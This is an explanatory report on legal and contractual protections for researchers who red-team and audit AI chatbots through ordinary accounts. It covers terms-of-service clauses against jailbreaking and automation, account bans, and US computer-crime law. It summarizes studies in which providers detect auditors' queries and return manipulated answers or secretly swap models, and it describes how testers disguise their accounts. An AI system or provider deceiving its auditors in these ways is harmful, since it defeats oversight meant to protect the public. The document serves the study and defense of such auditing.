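# Legal Safe Harbors for Independent Testing of AI Services Through Ordinary Accounts

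## Why outsiders test AI services as ordinary customers

Academics, journalists and nonprofit groups often test an AI service through an ordinary account, which is one opened on the terms offered to everyone, with no special access from the developer. They send prepared questions and record the responses. Some of these testers do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. Others do audit testing, in which they send matched requests that differ in one trait, such as the user's apparent sex, to see whether the service treats them differently.

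Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service, a contract that binds them to a usage policy listing forbidden uses. A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot will write a fraudulent email has to ask for one, and the usage policy may well forbid asking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws.

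Researchers can instead ask for permission, and some companies run access programs for selected researchers. These programs have problems with both who gets in and what they get to test. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped an application, though this comes from informal conversations rather than a count.

### What a developer's test channel can miss

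Besides providing a model, the developer of an AI service adds standing instructions, screens requests with classifiers (programs that flag certain topics), and decides which model answers which request. A test through an ordinary account measures all of this together, so it is useful for learning how the service treats the public. It is much less useful for learning why the service behaves as it does. Longpre and colleagues point out that when a closed system declines a request, an outsider can hardly tell whether a filter caught the input, the model itself abstained, or the user interface cut the answer off.

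A channel that the developer supplies may run a different version of the model than the one customers use. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety disclosure for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic explains that outside evaluators test different iterations, some without harmlessness training. This is useful for measuring how much a model knows about pathogens, because refusals would get in the way, but the results are for a version that ordinary customers cannot use.

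The filters may differ too. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. A partner who tests Mythos 5 therefore learns little about how often Fable 5's safeguards block requests from the public.

A company that knows who is asking is harder to audit. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) examines the case of a dedicated audit API, which lets an auditor's programs query the company's system. Suppose the law requires the approval rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men. The company can tell which queries come from the auditor and knows how the auditor will score the answers. If its real system fails the test, it can send back any set of decisions that passes. The auditor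 sees only those decisions, which look exactly like the output of a fair system, so more queries through the same API will not reveal the deception.

An auditor can check a company's answers against a second source that the company does not control, and the practical candidate is the interface the public uses. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with census data and a simple model that predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men. When the simulated company changed about 32% of women's negative results to positive in its answers to the auditor, an auditor who saw only those answers judged it compliant. Cross-checking 127 of 750 queries against the public interface caught the manipulation 70% of the time. The simulation shows what a dishonest company could do, but it is not evidence that any real company has done it.

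*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a similar spot check, in which the auditor can get the comparison answers from the provider's public API. In its simplest form, if the company alters a share *s* of its answers and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of checking at least one altered answer is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If the company alters 5% of its answers, 60 checks give a 95% chance. With chatbots, a single mismatch doesn't prove that the company altered an answer, because the same question can produce different answers without any alteration.

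Using an ordinary account does not always prevent a provider from recognizing a tester. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) both consider a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and that detects unusual test queries on its public service and treats them differently. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) adds that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it receives all the queries before it has to answer any. Testers therefore want to send their queries one at a time, and to make both the queries and the accounts look like those of customers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest rotating network addresses and imitating normal user behavior.

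Good testing methods will look a lot like spamming to a company's abuse team, and they put the tester in conflict with the contract. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) had already noted this conflict on social media, where audits that use sock puppets (accounts for invented users) or automated data collection often violate the platforms' terms.

Customer accounts also leave a great deal hidden from testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls assessments based on public information and public products "valuable but insufficient" and argues that auditors should see model internals, governance records and systems that a company uses only in-house. That is a sound argument for adding deeper access, but auditors who have it still need ordinary accounts to check whether customers get the same system the company showed the auditors.

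### The hidden safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. One paragraph described how the company planned to make the model less effective on requests for help building frontier language models, for example with training infrastructure or AI chip design, by means that would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced the paragraph, but the programmer Simon Willison copied it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

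Fable 5 openly handed flagged questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Here the customer would have kept receiving worse answers under the Fable 5 name. Anthropic listed three methods: rewriting the prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal signals as it runs), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of the model's parameters to change its behavior). It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

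Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic backed down by the next day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer statement explaining the decision. According to the statement, a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company ship quickly with few false alarms. By this reasoning, part of the appeal of hiding the safeguard was that outsiders would have trouble probing it.

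Under the revised system, Anthropic sends a flagged request in its apps to an older Opus model and tells the user. On the API, it blocks the request by default and gives a reason. App and API customers therefore still get different results, and the gap can be large. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the older model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The first score is closer to what an app user got, and the second to what a developer got with the API's default settings.

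The episode is weaker evidence for outside testing than it may seem, because Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard and no customer discovered it. At 0.03% of traffic, a tester would have needed about 10,000 randomly chosen requests for a 95% chance of getting one affected answer, and nothing in that answer would have shown that it was affected. A tester who already suspected something could have done better by sending a large batch of chip-design questions and comparing the scores with those of an earlier model. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes the same point about providers that secretly swap models for a fraction of requests. The swap is invisible in any single response, so a tester needs to analyze many responses statistically to detect it.

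### A hypothetical audit of political refusals

A tester who suspects that a chatbot refuses some users more often because of their politics might open two sets of accounts. The users in one set say they are conservative, and those in the other say they are liberal. Everything else about them matches, including age, job, region, subscription and time of day. She sends the same questions on contested political topics from both sets and compares the refusal rates.

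It is reasonable to suspect that an AI service treats users differently depending on their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) put invented user biographies in front of questions based on national election surveys and asked models for a rating. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused on the first attempt 25.5% of the time for conservative users, 16.2% for liberal users and 11.9% for politically neutral users. GPT-6 Luna refused only 2.4% of the time overall and showed no gap above five percentage points on any user trait. However, the study covered only refusals to give a survey rating, and a biography in a prompt is not the same as an account with a profile and a history. An audit through ordinary accounts would test the service as people actually use it.

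How many answers does she need? Say the true refusal rates are 10% for one group and 15% for the other. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15:

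n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 682

So she needs about 680 answers per group, or nearly 1,400 in all. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap, because the formula divides by the gap squared. She would need about 295 per group to detect the difference that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured in Claude Haiku 5.5, and more than 3,800 per group to detect a difference between 10% and 12%.

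The choice of questions matters as much as their number. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that ChatGPT refused conservative-leaning requests 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal users. It refused liberal-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservative users and 40% for liberal users. An audit that used equal numbers of both kinds of request and compared only the totals would find refusal rates of 56% and 58%, and would probably conclude that ChatGPT treated the two groups alike. The figures are old and weak evidence about current models, but combining the two kinds of request can still hide a difference. The tester has to decide in advance to analyze each kind separately, and she needs the full 680 answers per group for each.

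Asking 1,364 questions by hand takes about 45 hours at two minutes each, so the tester writes a script. She also needs several accounts per group. If each group had only one, any quirk of that account, such as an earlier warning or a feature the company was testing on some users, would look like an effect of politics.

Using several accounts does not completely solve the problem, because the formula assumes independent answers, and answers from the same account may resemble each other. If each account supplies 68 answers and the correlation between them is just 0.01, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + 67 × 0.01 = 1.67, to about 1,140 per group, or seventeen accounts. The users also have to be fictional, because nobody can truthfully be both a conservative and an otherwise identical liberal.

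She could avoid some of this by using the API from a single account and describing an invented user in each prompt. That would be cheaper and tidier, but it would skip the app's own instructions, profile settings and filters, which are part of what she set out to test.

### Three risks, and what a safe harbor is

The script, the extra accounts and the false profiles may each break the contract she accepted at sign-up. The company may close her accounts, as has happened to some good-faith researchers, and this would also stop any other research that depends on those accounts. She may also face a legal claim under contract, computer-crime or copyright law. Any of these can happen without the others, so a company that would never sue a graduate student can still quickly close her account.

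A safe harbor is a rule or promise that protects people from a stated penalty if they keep to stated conditions. In a blog post also titled *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues announced a 2024 open letter asking AI companies for two kinds. A legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue or threaten good-faith testers who follow its published rules. A technical safe harbor is its promise to leave their accounts open or, if it suspends them, to restore them after review. The published rules, called a disclosure policy, cover how outsiders may look for flaws, report them and publish them.

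Good-faith research means testing done to find and report flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. Longpre and colleagues took their definition from the US Department of Justice, which had written it for security flaws, and widened it to cover any unwanted behavior that a usage policy normally disallows. The wider definition matters for the political audit because a difference in refusal rates is not a security flaw, so a promise limited to security research might not protect the tester.

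In AI policy, "safe harbor" can also mean reduced penalties for audited companies that report their own violations. Brundage and colleagues use the term for protecting the people who do the examining, including professional auditors who might fear a lawsuit over an unwelcome finding. They warn against drafting the protection so broadly that neither developer nor auditor is liable for harm. Reduced penalties for self-reporting companies would not lower the legal risk to the tester with her two sets of accounts.

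## What the terms of service forbid and how accounts are closed

The terms of service a tester accepts depend on the product she signs up for. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals, while separate business terms apply to the API. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* apply to the Claude apps, and its API has separate terms.

OpenAI's terms took effect on January 1, 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that compares successive versions of such documents, found the same text in place on October 21. Anthropic's consumer terms took effect on October 8, 2025, and were still on its website in June 2026. Both companies revised their usage policies, which cover all their products, in the fall of 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12 and OpenAI's *Usage policies* on November 20.

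| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Automated querying | Consumers may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | No use of the consumer apps "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or permission |
| Safeguards | No "circumventing our safeguards" and no "unsolicited safety testing" | No jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic" |
| Identity | "Accurate and complete information" at registration | "Correct, current, and complete" account information |
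| Multiple accounts | No limit in the terms | No creating several accounts "to avoid detection" or get around guardrails |
| Return after a ban | No separate rule, but a general ban on circumventing "restrictions" | No return through a new, existing or borrowed account |
| Forbidden content | Includes fraud, weapons development and promotion of self-harm | Includes these, and also sexually explicit content |

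Other companies have allowed jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) only with permission. Google's general terms of May 2024 forbade it outside the company's own safety and bug testing programs. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 let users bypass safeguards only if they belonged to an official red team or had the company's approval.

### The political audit under these rules

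The script is the clearest breach. If it runs in the app, sends the questions and saves the answers, it breaks both companies' rules. (The wording differs a little. Anthropic restricts automated access, so a script that only typed the questions would still break the rule. OpenAI restricts automated extraction, so a tester who copied out every answer by hand might get away with it.)

She could run the audit without a script. After allowing for the similarity of answers from the same account, she needs about 2,280 answers, and collecting them by hand would take 76 hours at two minutes each. That is tedious but feasible for a funded project, and much less feasible for a student who wants to repeat the audit each time the company changes its model.

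Or she could use the API, where automation is normal. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses forbids getting around rate limits and extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services". Ordinary API calls within the limits should be allowed, but they wouldn't test the app.

Signing up an invented user with a false name or birth date breaks both companies' rules on account information. It is less clear whether false political views break a rule, because a user would normally mention them in a profile or a chat, not on a registration form. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid using the service "to deceive any person", and OpenAI's usage policies forbid "deceit", but these rules may not cover lying to a chatbot.

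Anthropic's usage policy also has a new section on fake personas and sock puppets, which bans personas and accounts that mislead people about where they come from. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the announcement of the revised policy, explains that the company had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms running networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The ban fits such networks much better than a tester whose invented users talk only to Claude. A strict reader could argue that it still covers the tester, because she hopes to mislead the staff who police Anthropic's accounts.

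She also needs about 34 accounts. Anthropic bans creating multiple accounts only when the purpose is to avoid detection, to circumvent guardrails, or to send "identical or similar inputs that otherwise violate" the policy. Her inputs are nearly identical, but a question about tax policy breaks no rule. The main difficulty is the ban on avoiding detection, because the methodological advice is to vary network addresses and imitate normal users, which is close to what the clause forbids.

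OpenAI's terms set no maximum number of accounts, but its payment system may. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card around November 2, 2026. Free accounts would avoid this limit, but testers could then test only what free users get. Borrowing cards and devices to get past the limit would conflict with the rule against circumventing restrictions.

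Asking the questions is the safest part of the audit. The auditor is only counting how often the service refuses, not trying to get past a safeguard, and Anthropic says in its policy that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". With OpenAI, she has to worry about "unsolicited safety testing", which the company does not define. The phrase could refer to using OpenAI's tools to probe other people's systems, but it appears next to the ban on circumventing OpenAI's own safeguards, which suggests it refers to tests of OpenAI's models. It is also unclear whether a study of political bias counts as *safety* testing.

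The same OpenAI document permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but the permission appears in a section about using OpenAI's models to train rival ones and applies "within these boundaries". It probably means that evaluation does not break the training rules so long as nobody trains a substitute model on the results. That is some help to a benchmarking company, but a weak defense for a tester whom OpenAI accuses of breaking a different rule on the same page. The training rules can also apply to a tester's data, since they cover evaluation outputs that someone later supplies for training a competing model. She should consider that before giving her transcripts to another AI developer.

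Red teamers are worse off, because both companies forbid much of what they ask models to produce, such as phishing emails, and neither makes a general exception for people who only want to see how the model responds. They can ask for permission, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to "specific partners" case by case, but each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Anthropic names two programs that adjust its safeguards for approved users, but these are for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which have little to do with fraud or political bias.

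The political audit would break far fewer rules if she recruited 17 real conservatives and 17 real liberals who already have accounts, and asked each to type in about 68 questions and copy out the answers. This would take each volunteer a little over two hours, and she would need no script, false names or extra accounts. The volunteers would have to do the typing themselves, because both companies forbid customers to make their accounts available to anyone else. The comparison would be less clean, because real conservatives and liberals also differ in age, region, job and chat history, and with only 17 on each side she could not adjust for all of that. The 34-account figure also depends on accounts within a group being nearly interchangeable, which real people's accounts are not.

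Even then, Anthropic would have grounds to object. Its consumer terms forbid conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". The clause separately forbids interfering with other people's use of the service, so conduct can breach the terms without any such interference. Read literally, the clause could cover publishing an accurate finding that Claude refuses conservatives more often than liberals. Anthropic seems very unlikely to enforce it that way in public, but a tester planning a year of work may not want to rely on that.

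### Anthropic's allowance for model testing and research

Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, quotes the October 8 announcement of Anthropic's new policy as exempting "model testing and research", which sounds like what testers want.

The exemption for testing applies only to the new ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic explained that the ban is meant for extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and that it does not cover testing, ordinary frustration or dark creative themes. A researcher who insults Claude for an hour to see whether its answers get worse can cite this exemption, but it does not protect one who runs a script in the app or opens accounts under false names.

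The exemption is also in the announcement and not in the policy, which states the cruelty rule in a single line. Anthropic wrote exceptions into other parts of the policy. Its hacking rules allow security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and its surveillance rules allow journalism and authorized security research within limits. The part that covers multiple accounts and jailbreaking has no comparable exception, only the possibility of prior authorization.

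*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that Anthropic will enforce the cruelty rule mainly through Claude's existing ability to end a conversation. The rule itself doesn't mention bans, as the article notes, but the policy's general enforcement clause applies to every rule in it, so Anthropic could still close an account for cruelty.

### From detection to appeal

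Enforcement starts with monitoring. Anthropic has a Safeguards Team for this, and OpenAI announced in 2022 that it would look for violations with automated and manual methods. A blocked answer may be the first sign a user notices, and it does not necessarily lead to further action.

On paper, the companies need different amounts of certainty before they act. Anthropic can act if it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy. Under its consumer terms, it can suspend or terminate access if it believes the user has breached them. OpenAI can do so if it determines that there was a breach. This sounds stricter, but OpenAI can also act if it determines that someone's use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI". In practice, the company always makes the judgment itself, and the user finds out afterwards.

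A warning may come next. ConductAtlas found that Anthropic's previous policy listed only throttling, suspension and termination, and that the November version added warnings. The company now reserves the right to "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". Anthropic can choose any of these options, so it can terminate access without trying the others first. The consumer terms allow suspension without notice.

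Throttling could damage an audit more than a ban, because a tester knows when she has lost an account but may not notice when the company quietly restricts one. If the restrictions change the answers some of her accounts receive, she may mistake the difference for political bias, especially if the monitoring system is more likely to flag questions from one group of users. As a precaution, she can send every account the same few neutral questions each day and set aside the results from any account that starts behaving differently.

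When Anthropic terminates access, it may also delete the account's conversations and other data, so a tester should save each answer outside the service as soon as she gets it. Anthropic gives no refund on a subscription if it terminated access because of a violation.

A ban on one account can contractually bar a tester from using her others. Anthropic forbids getting around a ban by using an existing account or opening a new one. If it closes one of the tester's 34 accounts, she arguably breaks the policy by sending another question from any of the remaining 33. A colleague who lends her an account to finish the study breaks it too.

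Both companies accept appeals, OpenAI through its support team and Anthropic through its support center. OpenAI promises in its usage policies to "work to make things right" if it made a mistake. Neither company's consumer terms set a deadline for an answer or provide a separate review for researchers. A tester who appealed by explaining that her accounts belonged to an audit would reveal the audit to the company being audited and would effectively admit to using false names.

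Running the same test last year without trouble also doesn't mean she can safely run it again. Under both companies' terms, a delay in enforcing a rule does not waive the right to enforce it later.

Anthropic invites users to flag biased answers with the thumbs-down button. Under its consumer terms, it stores conversations flagged this way and will use them for training even if the user has opted out. The same applies to conversations Anthropic flags for safety review. An audit question that ends up in the training data is less useful for the next audit, so a tester is better off keeping some questions in reserve.

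Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 7,900 a day. Automated systems presumably make most of these decisions. Even if only one ban in a thousand were mistaken, that would be 1,450 accounts in six months. The total does not show how many of the banned users were testing the model, and many were probably spammers, fraudsters or resellers. But the volume suggests that a researcher's account is unlikely to get much individual attention before Anthropic closes it.

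### Bans over reverse engineering in 2026

In the fall of 2026, people were using AI coding agents to reverse engineer the software in devices they owned, so they could put new operating systems on smart TVs and revive gadgets that the manufacturers had abandoned. In *Reverse Engineer Anything*, a 404 Media article, Koebler (2026) reported that some of them had lost access to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One user who had worked on Samsung TVs said OpenAI had banned his account for "cyber abuse". Others reported warnings or restrictions.

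These people were using a model to examine other companies' products, not auditing the model itself. Their cases are relevant because they show how the enforcement system treats activity that resembles an attack, as red teaming does.

Koebler quotes Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, who wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from "difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni also wrote that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and that a fix was on the way. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of bans to October 12 and his statement to October 26. Users therefore learned that they had probably not broken a rule only after two weeks and much public complaint.

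This fits the written terms fairly well. OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering covers its own services, not a customer's television. But its usage policies also forbid compromising "another's system or property" and attempting to infringe intellectual property, so some projects could have broken those rules. Outsiders can't tell which bans were errors.

机器之心 describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering. After 11 days, the company restored his account and apologized by email, adding that it had never prohibited reverse engineering. This is a relatively good outcome, but an 11-day ban would be enough to spoil the political audit. If half of one group of accounts were suspended for that long and the company updated the model in the meantime, the two groups' answers would no longer all come from the same version of the service.

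Claude users had a milder version of the problem. According to Koebler, they ran into "safety checks" when they asked Claude Code to decompile software (turn a finished program back into readable code). VPNLab.io notes that the reports of bans concerned only OpenAI. Anthropic's policy permits security research on systems that users own, so here too the automated safeguards seem to have been stricter than the written rules, and a tester who follows the policy can still be blocked.

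The same Chinese report also describes a much less clear case, in which social media users began complaining on November 8 of mass bans at OpenAI, some of which came without even an email. Many of the affected accounts had reportedly resold API credits, shared logins or passed Codex access on to others, but some people said they had only used the service themselves. OpenAI had made no public statement when the report appeared, and the explanations in circulation were guesses. The complaints don't prove that any bans were mistaken, since people who break the rules also complain. The list of suspicious signs still matters to testers, because several accounts under one person's control look a lot like a reselling operation.

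### Reid Southen's tests of Midjourney

The best-known ban of someone testing a model is that of Reid Southen, a concept artist in the film industry. In late 2023, he found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the tests in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which IEEE Spectrum published in January 2024. Many of the prompts did not name a film or a character, and one was just the word "screencap".

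According to Marcus and Southen, Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and it did not refund his subscription. He paid for a new account, ran more tests and published more images, and Midjourney banned him again. Marcus and Southen inferred the reason for the bans from their timing.

Shortly before Christmas 2023, Midjourney also changed its terms. The new terms prohibited using the service to "try to violate" other people's intellectual property rights, and threatened users who did so with legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen pointed out that this could discourage red teaming. The word "try" is awkward for testers because checking whether a model copies films means giving it the chance to do so, and the company can describe the same prompt as an attempt to infringe. Southen could answer that he was testing how the model would respond to a generic request,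 and that a paying customer might type the same thing innocently.

The second account is harder to defend under rules like those Anthropic adopted for 2026, which would make it a breach regardless of what he did with it. He also used it to get the additional evidence. A strict rule against returning after a ban lets the company end an outsider's investigation with its first decision, even if that decision is wrong, unless an appeal succeeds.

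His case is unusually clear because he posted his results as he went, so others could see what he was doing when the bans came. Most suspensions leave no such record, because users don't have to publish what they typed and companies don't have to publish why they acted.

### Whether bans deter research

In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues offered evidence both that companies have banned researchers and that the threat of a ban stops people from doing research. They reported that four companies had suspended accounts during research, and they drew on informal conversations among researchers about the effects. This sample is imperfect, as they acknowledged.

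People who have lost an account have more reason to talk about bans, and researchers who already favor a safe harbor are more likely to discuss one. Both would make the problem look bigger than it is. On the other hand, counts of suspended accounts miss people who read the terms and decided against a project. Published studies can't show how big the problem is either, because they come from the people who went ahead.

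The bans cost Southen money but did not stop him from publishing. He was, however, an established professional with a personal stake in whether image models copy films. A doctoral student whose other projects depend on the same account has more to lose and less reason to persist. Longpre and colleagues are mostly concerned about people like this student, and Southen's persistence is little evidence of what they would do.

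There is some evidence that people respond to reverse-engineering bans by going elsewhere. Koebler reports that people doing this work are moving to alternatives where they don't have to worry about losing an account, and expects future work to use open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. VPNLab.io describes the same shift among researchers who check what their devices send back to manufacturers. These are again reports from people who chose to speak, with no count of how many stayed.

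Someone who wants to modify a television can use whichever television works, but an auditor who wants to know how ChatGPT treats conservatives has to test ChatGPT. If she switches to an open-weight model to protect her account, her paper may still be good, but it will be about a different system. Bans could therefore shift research away from the most widely used services without reducing the number of studies, and a count of publications would not show this shift.

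A better test would survey a random sample of researchers who had published on a topic such as bias in language models, and ask whether they had dropped or redesigned a study because of a company's terms. It would ask about redesigns separately, since moving from the app to the API is probably much more common than giving up. It is reasonable to believe that the risk of a ban puts off some researchers, because the suspensions are real and the rules are broad, but without such a survey any estimate of how many is close to a guess.

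## When breaking a website's terms is a computer crime

A company can close a tester's accounts for breaking its terms of service. For years, US prosecutors could also argue that breaking the terms was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorized computer access. A judge rejected that argument in 2020, in a case that researchers had brought over audit testing, and the Supreme Court weakened it further in 2021. These decisions don't settle every case, and the law is least clear for a tester who opens a new account after a ban.

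### The offense in section 1030(a)(2)(C)

The part of the CFAA that matters most to testers is section 1030(a)(2)(C) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. To convict someone under it, a prosecutor has to prove four things:

- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
- She had no authorization, or she exceeded the authorization she had.
- She obtained information by doing so.
- The information came from a "protected computer".

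Lack of authorization is the only element of the crime that would be hard to prove against someone auditing a chatbot. The auditor sends questions intentionally and obtains information from the answers. Protected computers include any involved in interstate or foreign commerce, even outside the US, so the servers behind a commercial AI service qualify.

Congress left "without authorization" undefined but defined "exceeds authorized access" as using legitimate access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Lawyers argued for two decades about what makes a user "entitled", and the Supreme Court case eventually depended on the meaning of the word "so".

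A first offense carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, if she was furthering another crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud), or if the information was worth more than $5,000. A repeat offense can bring ten years. A university researcher counting refusals would probably face only the one-year maximum, while a consultant selling the same audit to a rival AI company would be more likely to face the five-year maximum. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the defendant caused or intended any harm. The law also covers conspiracy, so a professor who plans the study could be charged along with the student who runs it.

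Two other CFAA offenses could apply to testing. The first is accessing a computer without authorization, or beyond one's authorization, to commit fraud. It excludes cases in which the person was after only the use of the computer, and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. A tester with free accounts under false names could argue that she obtained only the use of the computer. The second offense is intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands, and it can apply even to someone with permission to use the computer. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, so a test designed to knock a service offline could qualify, but a prompt that gets a model to write a phishing email would not.

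### Terms of service as limits on access

On the broad reading of the CFAA, a website's terms determine what its users are entitled to obtain, so someone who breaks the terms and keeps reading the site exceeds her authorized access. The ACLU's complaint in *Sandvig v. Lynch* (2016) quotes a Justice Department manual that took this view. According to the manual, it was "relatively easy to prove" that a defendant had only limited authority if the limits were in writing, such as in terms of service.

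Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms is a computer crime. In 2003 the First Circuit, in New England, wrote that an explicit statement on a website could make access unauthorized. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that breaking a site's terms was not enough by itself.

The ACLU could point to two cases in which prosecutors had relied partly on a site's terms to bring criminal charges. In *United States v. Drew*, a woman had lied about her age and opened a false Myspace account to bully her daughter's teenage classmate. The jury acquitted her of the felony, and the judge threw out a misdemeanor conviction because the law would be unconstitutionally vague if it covered breaches of a site's terms. In *United States v. Lowson*, ticket resellers had broken Ticketmaster's terms and tried to defeat its technical barriers. Both cases involved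 more than a broken contract, and none of the defendants was a researcher.

Under the broad reading, running the political audit's script would be a crime because it breaks OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. Companies could also change what counts as a crime at any time by revising their terms. For example, Midjourney's revision of its terms after Reid Southen's tests could have made the next tester's prompts a federal offense.

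### The researchers who sued

In June 2016, four professors and the nonprofit publisher of the news site The Intercept sued the US attorney general over the provision. The case's name changed with the attorney general, from *Sandvig v. Lynch* to *Sandvig v. Sessions* and later *Sandvig v. Barr*.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented them, began with how investigators find discrimination offline. In a paired test of a real estate agent, two people of different races pose as equally qualified homeseekers and make the same inquiry. A single applicant can rarely tell that an agent has steered her away from a home, because she doesn't know what the agent offered others. The US housing department runs a national study of this kind about once a decade. In the study published in 2013, which covered 28 metropolitan areas, agents told Black, Latino and Asian testers about fewer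 homes than white testers, and showed them fewer.

Housing testers lie about who they are, and the law has long accepted this. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that they can sue over discrimination they encounter, and Congress later created a program to fund testing. Online, lying about who you are usually breaks the website's terms.

Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois wanted to know whether property websites showed different homes to users of different races. They planned to build bots that would create fake users and browse in ways associated with a particular race. A program would record the homes the websites showed each fake user.

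Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned a test of hiring websites. They would first collect the profiles of randomly selected real job seekers as a baseline, and pose as employers to see how the sites ranked candidates. They would then invent job seekers who differed in traits such as race or gender, have them apply for invented jobs, and compare the rankings. To keep real people from applying, they would state in each job title that the job was not real. They would delete the accounts and jobs at the end. Every hiring site they meant to study banned sock puppets. Apart from its subject, the plan closely resembles the political audit.

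The plaintiffs argued that the CFAA provision restricted too much speech, including their own research. They also argued that it interfered with the right to petition the government, was too vague, and gave lawmaking power to private companies.

### The 2018 ruling on standing and free speech

In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, the government asked Judge John D. Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to dismiss the case. He ruled in March 2018 that one of the claims could go ahead.

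Nobody had charged the researchers or threatened to, so they first had to show standing, meaning an injury real enough to sue over. To challenge the law before anyone enforced it against them, they had to show that they planned to do something the Constitution arguably protects, that a statute forbids it, and that they faced a credible threat of prosecution.

The government's best argument was that it had no interest in prosecuting people like the researchers. It cited a 2014 memo in which it had told prosecutors only that a charge based solely on a breach of terms "may not be warranted". At Bates's suggestion, it added an affidavit from John Lynch, the head of its computer crime section, who did not expect the department to prosecute on such facts. Bates was unconvinced, writing that "many things that we do not expect in fact come to pass". The government had not ruled out prosecuting the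 researchers, and it had brought the *Drew* case.

Bates also had to decide whether the First Amendment protects speech on a private company's website. He compared websites to the food trucks on the National Mall in Washington. Although a truck is a private business, police can't arrest a customer for telling people in line that the food is bad, but they can arrest someone who breaks in after it closes. He reasoned that a site likewise stays part of the public internet if anyone can create an account, even when accounts come with contract terms, but that a technical barrier can make part of it private. Recording what a public site displays and harmlessly misrepresenting one's identity to it could both be protected speech.

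He then read the CFAA more narrowly than the government did. In his view, the law concerned which information a person obtained, regardless of her purpose or methods. Under that reading, neither automatically recording a public page nor using a bot was a crime, because he considered a bot only a faster way to collect what a person could have read herself.

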